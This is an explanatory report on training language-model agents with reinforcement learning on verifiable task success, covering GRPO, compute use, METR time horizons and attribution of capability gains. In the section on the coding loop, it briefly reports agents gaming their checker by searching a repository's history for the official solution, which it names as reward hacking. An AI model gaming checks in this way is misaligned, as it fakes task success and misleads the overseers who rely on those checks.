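# Reinforcement learning on task success: will it keep improving language-model agents, and what limits it?

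## How are language-model agents trained on task success?

Reinforcement learning on task success trains a language model by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing what it did in the successful attempts. A checker decides which attempts succeeded, for example by running a test suite on a software repair or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known one. Researchers mostly call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Since late 2024, AI developers have used it to turn question-answering models into agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor.

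### Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the previous tokens, it predicts the next one, and repeating this step produces a whole passage (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers inside the network, and all training consists of adjusting them.

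Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of that name, describes pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers, followed by a "mid-training" phase of 3.55 trillion tokens with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but has no particular tendency to complete tasks. Given a bug report, it may continue with a second bug report, because one often follows another on a web page.

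In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write prompts with good responses, and the model trains to reproduce the responses. It still learns by next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and better-chosen set of texts. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity. For example, demonstrating a four-hour programming job takes someone four hours.

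Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations. The model produces outputs, each output is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The first widespread version based the score on human preferences. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. RL on task success instead bases the reward on a check of the result.

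In practice, developers don't always follow this order. Microsoft AI, for example, went straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations of reasoning. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged them by fine-tuning a single model on their outputs, and finished with another short round of reinforcement learning.

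### One coding task through the loop

Suppose a public calendar library mishandled leap years, a user reported the fault, and a developer fixed it and added some tests. Microsoft AI's pipeline turns such an episode into a training task. It restores the code to its state just before the fix, installs everything the library needs inside a container (a sealed software package that behaves the same on any machine), uses the user's report as the problem statement, and hides the new tests. The task, the tools and this starting state together make up the environment. The environment is replayable, meaning that Microsoft AI can reset it to the same state and run it many times in parallel. To build these environments, Microsoft AI began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub, kept about 4.87 million that had a linked problem report, and ended with 265,617 environments that passed all its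 automatic checks.

A rollout is one complete attempt. The model receives the problem statement and descriptions of two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that replaces text in files. It writes some reasoning and a tool call. A program called the harness executes the call in the container and adds the output to the context, the text the model works from. The model then writes again. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, formally represents each moment of a rollout as the current state of the environment and the context that the harness retains. In the calendar example, the agent might list the files, open the date module, write a short script that reproduces the error, change one line, run the library's existing tests and stop. If it doesn't stop, the harness ends the rollout at a limit on steps, context length or time.

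Several rollouts start from the same state at once, each in its own container. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that agents edit files and databases, so without isolation one rollout's edits would corrupt another. The rollouts diverge despite sharing a starting state, because the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, and a small early difference can lead it to open a different file.

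In Microsoft AI's setup, the checker then runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the developer's real fix and passed after it must now pass, which shows that the agent repaired the fault. Tests that passed all along must still pass, which shows that the agent broke nothing else. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an account of training an openly released coding agent, uses a reward of 1 if the selected tests pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise, even if the agent found the right file. Other tasks need a judging model instead of tests, and either kind of checker can fail. Microsoft AI caught agents searching a repository's stored history for the official solution. This is reward hacking, which means satisfying the checker without doing the intended task.

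Finally, the training program updates the model's weights to make the tokens of successful rollouts more probable and those of failed rollouts less probable. It excludes the text that the tools returned, since the model did not write it. The updated model then produces new rollouts, and the loop repeats. Together AI ran 64 tasks at a time with eight rollouts each, so every update needed 512 containers. At that rate, 200 updates require about 100,000 rollouts.

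### GRPO, with numbers

The update needs to know how hard to push on each rollout, and in which direction. The most common rule is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with the others on the same task:

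Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative.

Say that two of eight attempts at the calendar task succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so the raw advantages are 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for each success and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each failure. For the standard deviation, square these distances and average them: (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, whose square root is 0.433. Dividing gives about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The pushes cancel across the group, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58 apart from rounding. (The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size, as here. Some software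 divides by one less, which would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

The same sum for other outcomes shows where the signal comes from:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

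In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The formula actually gives zero divided by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The task reward then doesn't change the weights, and the computation used for those eight rollouts is wasted. This is the usual outcome for hard tasks. If the model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and even in a group of 128, all fail 28% of the time. Microsoft AI uses groups of 128 but makes 16 attempts first, and continues only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. Its training therefore concentrates on tasks the model can already do sometimes.

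When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the task isn't necessarily hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in this kind of training, describes a first run on a beginner's exercise in which the reward never changed. It attributes this to a 256-token cap on each answer, which cut off every attempt before it finished. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

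In the table, a lone success in a group of eight gets a push of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for a success in an evenly split group, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies near-unanimous results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, and Together AI left out the division for similar reasons. However, the division seems to make little difference to performance. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. They found similar performance on mathematics problems whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's, or didn't divide at all.

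Every token that the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the calendar repair succeeds, the update favors both the step that located the faulty line and a pointless directory listing. Working out which steps caused the success is called credit assignment, and plain GRPO addresses it only by averaging over many rollouts. The algorithm does limit how far one batch can move the model. It compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability at the time of the rollout, and once the ratio passes a set bound, moving further in the rewarded direction no longer increases the training objective. With a bound of 1.2, raising a token's probability from 0.20 increases the objective only up to 0.24.

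### Success rates and compute

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Over 200 training updates, Together AI's agent rose from 23% to 42% pass@1 on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Together AI started from Qwen3-32B, a model that could already reason in text, so the company's phrase "only reinforcement learning" describes just the training it added.

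The same agent solved 71% of tasks in at least one of sixteen attempts (pass@16). If every attempt at every task had an independent 42% chance of success, sixteen attempts would solve nearly all the tasks. The agent failed all sixteen attempts on 29% of them, so the 42% average combines tasks it does reliably with tasks it almost never does. Reaching 71% in practice would require identifying a successful attempt for each task. When Together AI used automatic methods to pick one of the sixteen, the success rate was 59%.

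Time horizon, a measure that the evaluation organization METR popularized, accounts for the size of the tasks, which neither figure does. It measures size by how long a task takes a human expert. Evaluators time experts on a range of tasks, run the agent on the same ones, and find the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. At that level, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself may take much more or less time. Its horizon at 80% success is shorter than its horizon at 50%.

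RL compute is the computation used for rollouts and weight updates during reinforcement learning. Researchers measure it in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) or GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Together AI's run used 64 chips for six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. Rollouts take up much of the compute because every task needs a group of them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed a GRPO run without tools on a 32-billion-parameter model and found that generating rollouts took 49% of the time in each training step, or 58% when the model wrote longer reasoning. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement-learning job, 4,096 GPUs generated rollouts while 768 updated the weights, according to Lockwood's notes on the report.

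The two counts can differ when agents use tools, because a chip that waits for a test suite to finish performs no arithmetic but still costs money by the hour. To keep chips busy, developers usually run rollouts and updates at the same time and accept that some rollouts come from slightly outdated weights. Microsoft AI discards a rollout once the weights that produced it are more than eight versions old.

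Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Longer reasoning increases it, as does trying a task sixteen times and keeping the best result. More inference compute can raise a score without any change to the weights, as it did in Together AI's case, from 42% to 59%. A gap between two models' scores may therefore reflect both better training and more inference compute per task.

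### From single answers to hours of work

OpenAI's o1 made this kind of training famous in September 2024. OpenAI published a chart showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with both training compute and inference compute, but it did not publish the training recipe. DeepSeek published its own recipe with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning, and used the resulting model, R1-Zero, to seed the reasoning of the full model. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining total.

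Both models mostly answered self-contained questions. Mathematics suited the method because a rollout was one stretch of text and the checker only had to compare the final answer with the correct one. Zhang and colleagues formally describe this older setting as a decision problem that ends after one step. In their description, an agent takes many steps in an environment that it sees only in part and that its own actions change. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 combined reasoning with tool use, after training with more than ten times the RL compute of o1. Together AI's coding agent dates from July of that year and was tested with a limit of 100 steps per task.

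By 2026 the attempts had become far longer. In a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of training, reproduced by Lambert, the median mathematics or science rollout took seven minutes and a single turn, while the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Training tasks in *Avalon-M1* (2026) include writing a C compiler and rebuilding the database program Redis in the programming language Rust. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites runs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (December 2026) describes reinforcement learning on a three-trillion-parameter model with a million-token context, using a cluster of 10,000 chips.

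GRPO is harder to apply to long rollouts because it compares rollouts of the same task. When a rollout outgrows the context, the harness summarizes the earlier part and continues, which splits one attempt into several training pieces that no longer line up with those from other attempts. Wolfe reports that GLM-5.2's developers returned to PPO and its critic for this reason, though the loop of attempts, checks and updates stayed the same.

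### Reading a compute curve

Charts of these gains nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor, typically ten. Microsoft AI, for instance, describes its model's improvement as "log-linear", meaning that it forms a straight line on such a chart. Each equal gain along that line takes more compute than the last. If an agent scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 10,000 and 60% after 100,000, the first ten-point gain takes 9,000 GPU-hours and the second takes 90,000. On an ordinary axis, the same results would form a curve that flattens early.

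A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the straight line must eventually flatten. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit their results with an S-shaped curve that approaches a ceiling, the success rate that training would reach with unlimited RL compute, which may be well below 100%. The value of a percentage point also varies. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, which may matter more to a user than going from 40% to 50%.

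So a method can keep working while each further gain costs more. Whether RL on task success will keep improving agents depends on whether performance still rises with more compute, and on whether developers can afford the next tenfold increase in compute and find the gain worth the price.

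## How much have agents improved, and how much of that comes from reinforcement learning?

By early 2026, the best agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert more than a working day, and they have improved a good deal since. Reinforcement learning explains much of the improvement in 2024 and early 2025, when the scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents rose while the base models barely changed. Its share of the gains in 2026 is harder to estimate, because pretraining improved quickly at the same time and AI agents had begun to do some of the research.

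### Where agents stand in late 2026

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks that call for skills in software engineering or research. METR fits each model's results with a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon. If β were 1, the model would succeed on 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon and on 80% of tasks a quarter as long.

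METR published most of the estimates below in January 2026. The last one comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR employee.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
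| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

That is roughly a 200-fold increase in three years. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models from 2023 on, and 89 days for models from 2024 on.

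By then, few tasks in the suite were still too hard for the best models. In November, METR published its next version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the method but adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The horizon in this update doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year.

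Models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while the best models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

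The finding that time horizons double every few months is better supported than any particular horizon, such as 12 hours. In the January suite, 31 tasks had a human time of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other 26. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

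Even the doubling time depends on how hard the tasks are for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the table, GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, falls within this easier range, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, is past it. Some of the sudden growth around the arrival of reasoning models may come from the choice of tasks.

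The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring ordinary work. It gives agents freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is far too large to be noise, but Fable 5.2 still falls short on most projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that no model met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

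### Gains on a nearly fixed base model

A new model usually differs from the last one in several ways, so measuring what reinforcement learning (RL) contributes ideally means comparing two models with the same pretraining but different amounts of RL.

Together AI's coding agent comes close to this ideal because the company changed only the reinforcement learning, and pass@1 rose from 23% to 42%. That run was small, and its starting model was well behind the best models of the time. On a larger scale, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reportedly built its coding model Composer 1.5 with twenty times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model. Cursor presumably expected a return on that increase, but the increase alone doesn't show how much the model improved.

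The best evidence for the largest developers dates from December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer released the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI had released its own two weeks earlier. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5) = 0.69. At a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. A lower average loss over a large body of text means a better base model. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss because it happens after pretraining.

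Kaplan set these losses against the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
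| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only comparisons within a company mean anything.)

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's models have lately gained about 29 points a year, so 22 points is around nine months of progress at the 2026 pace. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but no comparable reasoning training, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. On these figures, reinforcement learning added about twice as many points as better pretraining.

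The same rows may show diminishing returns. The score rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but 6.5 from o1 to o3, a step that took more than ten times the RL compute. Two steps are too few to establish a curve, and o3 also learned to use tools, which the index may not fully reflect.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering. It scored 7.6 points higher than its immediate predecessor and 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no measurable change in loss.

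Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share the same base, let alone that they differ only in reinforcement learning, because developers also revise their fine-tuning data between releases. Kaplan also chose these examples to argue against OpenAI's proposal that developers use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. He argued that loss doesn't measure the improvement from large-scale RL. Still, the scores are hard to explain without that improvement. If better pretraining had produced most of the gains of 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4.5 should have beaten o3, but it scored 12 points lower.

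The uneven progress across subjects also fits this reading. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools, in a setup that recent RL training has not focused on. A better base model should help everywhere. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

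### What else improved

Anthropic's base models started improving in 2026. Their loss had stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, but it fell to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November, and 0.225 for an internal model from the same month. The internal model has an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

The Fable models show both kinds of progress. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, AECI rose by 4.7 points while loss barely fell, from 0.250 to 0.248, so the gain must have come mostly from changes made after pretraining. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, AECI rose by 4.8 points and loss fell by 0.011, so better pretraining probably accounts for much of that gain.

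Another comparison favors pretraining more clearly. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through post-training (everything that follows pretraining, including RL) in the same batch, and Fable 5.2 has the larger base model. The two are only 2 points apart on AECI, but Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Part of that difference may come from the effort setting, but a better base model seems able to help a great deal on long, messy projects, even when it barely changes the score on a composite of benchmarks.

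OpenAI's pretraining progress sped up even more. According to 机器之心, METR calculated that the company's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as before, while its ECI scores showed no matching acceleration. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the company made its progress from o1 onward with base models that had hardly improved, which again suggests that reinforcement learning was the main source of those earlier gains.

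OpenAI's scores did not jump along with its pretraining, possibly because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. METR's researchers offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures prediction without letting the model reason first, while benchmarks let it reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Two base models with the same loss may not benefit equally from that reasoning.

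Longer thinking is the hardest factor to separate from RL, because RL is largely what makes it useful. o1 gains a lot from thinking longer because its training rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, while GPT-4o would gain little from being told to write 20,000 tokens before answering. Part of the 15.5-point gap between them therefore comes from inference compute, which users pay for on every run, but that compute would not have produced the improvement without the training. Extra inference compute is a separate factor only when the weights stay the same, as when Together AI chose among sixteen attempts.

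Scaffolds, or harnesses, seem to matter less, at least on METR's tasks. In January METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on Vivaria to 6 on Inspect and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are at most about 50%, compared with a 200-fold rise over three years. The comparison doesn't cover commercial harnesses that developers tune to a particular model, which may add more.

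That leaves distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. It can make a small model look like a success for its own reinforcement learning when most of the gains came from the teacher. In a comment under Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, 2001zhaozhao points out that Kaplan compares Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on a single chart of alignment scores. The commenter had assumed that the two smaller models were distilled, but infers from the chart that all four probably went through their own RL, which is weak evidence. In any case, distillation passes capability from one model to another, so it can't by itself explain how the strongest model became so capable. However, the strongest model is often unreleased. By September, Anthropic had an internal model with an AECI of 181.8, higher than the score of the Fable 5.2 it released in November.

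### How much compute went into the 2026 models

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in a post published alongside Kaplan's article that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, often far less. By his account, the company did not simply train much larger models that year. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in their frontier AI laws, so many of the most capable models in the world may fall below it.

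Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms, which have improved so much that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's capability than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. Compute still matters in his account, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

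For most of the 2026 models, McCandlish gave only an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, without dividing it between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). If the limit covers both, RL for those models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and there is a lot of room to increase it. If it covers pretraining alone, RL could have used any amount of compute. Either way, much bigger pretraining runs don't explain the difference between most of the 2026 models and their predecessors. The remaining explanations are better methods, better data, and more or better RL.

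Kaplan treats pretraining and RL as partial substitutes. He warns that if developers agreed to cap pretraining, they would use very intensive RL on smaller base models instead. Anthropic already runs thousands of RL environments. Kaplan has an interest in making this argument because it counts against OpenAI's proposal, but the argument would make little sense if people at Anthropic thought RL could bring little further improvement.

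### Did reinforcement learning cause both speed-ups?

Another approach is to look at when progress sped up, as nostalgebraist did in November 2026 on the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The highest ECI score at any given time began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

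Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping with its research. Nobody had proposed this for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist finds this combination of explanations odd. If reinforcement learning doubled the pace and AI assistance doubled it again, the industry should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, at a different time. The simplest explanation would be that both used large-scale RL on reasoning, and Anthropic did so later.

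The main problem with nostalgebraist's explanation is that it requires Anthropic to have waited until late 2025 to do reinforcement learning at full scale. Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.6-point gain suggests that the training was working by then. Such a delay is possible, since a developer can release a reasoning model well before it has the environments and infrastructure for a much larger run. But the drop in Anthropic's pretraining loss could instead explain at least part of the acceleration.

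RL may not have produced as sharp a change at OpenAI as the ECI suggests. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a large increase in RL might bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of less than half that. The doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and around 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps despite large increases in RL. That is still an acceleration, but it is less than twofold and more gradual than one would expect from a single breakthrough.

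### The case for AI-assisted research

The rival explanation, AI automation, comes from METR, which spent months inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The estimate is uncertain, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks the pace may have picked up at first for a mix of reasons, but that AI automation is probably the large majority of the reason it remains high.

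Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the attribution and have to take it largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's view still deserves weight because METR has seen far more than nostalgebraist has.

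Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimates how much help researchers would need for the explanation to hold. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If only progress in methods is accelerating, it has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute. If compute grows no faster than before, tripling output takes nine times the labor, since √9 = 3, and doubling it takes four times. Ideas also get harder to find over time, so Cotra estimates that labor would have to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

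Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a more careful test of a much narrower question. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one engineering task. No group worked without AI, so the total speed-up from AI could be much larger than 1.8-fold. Still, the result makes it plausible that each new model noticeably shortens research engineering.

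*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reads OpenAI's own figures as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers at OpenAI use about ten times as many coding-agent tokens as in July, and lines of code per contributor have grown about eightfold, yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly leveled off. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if agents had doubled the pace at one company, one would expect a similar effect at the other. This is a fair point, but experiments could level off because compute is scarce, and a researcher with better tools might run the same number of experiments and choose them better.

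The shape of the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning either. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data for Anthropic and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, so the jump may be due mostly to pretraining. METR had rejected the idea of a jump with no later acceleration, and the internal models are evidence against it. But a jump plus a moderate acceleration leaves less of the improvement to attribute to AI-assisted research or reinforcement learning.

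OpenAI may provide the best test of whether large-scale RL or AI-assisted research is responsible for the speed-up. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI has already had its speed-up from large-scale RL, so its pace shouldn't change much as its agents catch up with Anthropic's. If AI-assisted research is responsible, OpenAI's improvement should speed up again. The recent fall in its pretraining loss could be the start of that second speed-up, or it could come from the backlog of ordinary research that gw describes.

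The two explanations also overlap more than the argument suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent acceleration to RL making progress easier for a given amount of research effort. The agents now helping with Anthropic's research also got much of their coding skill from RL. If they have doubled the pace of that research, some of the speedup is due to RL, even where it led to improvements in pretraining.

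## How does performance rise as one model gets more reinforcement learning?

As a fixed base model gets more reinforcement learning (RL), its success rate on new problems of the same kind rises smoothly for a while and then flattens. Where it flattens depends on the training recipe, the size of the model, the length of its answers and the set of tasks, so a plateau in one experiment isn't a limit on the method. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with a single answer, and the few published curves for agents are much rougher.

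### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues, who call their final training recipe ScaleRL, ran the largest of these experiments. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. Every 100 updates, they measured performance as the model's average success rate over 16 attempts at each held-out problem.

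Most of their runs used 16,000 GPU-hours or less. The longest used 100,000, the same number that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, but on newer chips and a much smaller model. It lasted 7,400 updates, which works out at roughly 18 passes through the training problems. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of this run, extended the curve to 100,000, and found that the later measurements fell close to it. The curve is

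R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here *R* is the success rate after *C* GPU-hours of RL, and *R₀* is the success rate before RL. *A* is the ceiling, so *A* − *R₀* is the most that RL can add. *Cmid* is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain, because the denominator is 2 when *C* equals *Cmid*. The exponent *B* sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. With a larger *B*, the run gets close to its ceiling sooner after the midpoint.

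Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of A = 0.61 to their standard recipe. With that ceiling and three values invented for illustration (R₀ = 0.25, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours), RL can add at most A − R₀ = 0.36.

- After 4,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 0.25 + 0.36/2 = 0.43.
- After 40,000, it is 0.25 + 0.36/1.1, or about 0.58.
- After 400,000, it is 0.25 + 0.36/1.01, or about 0.61.

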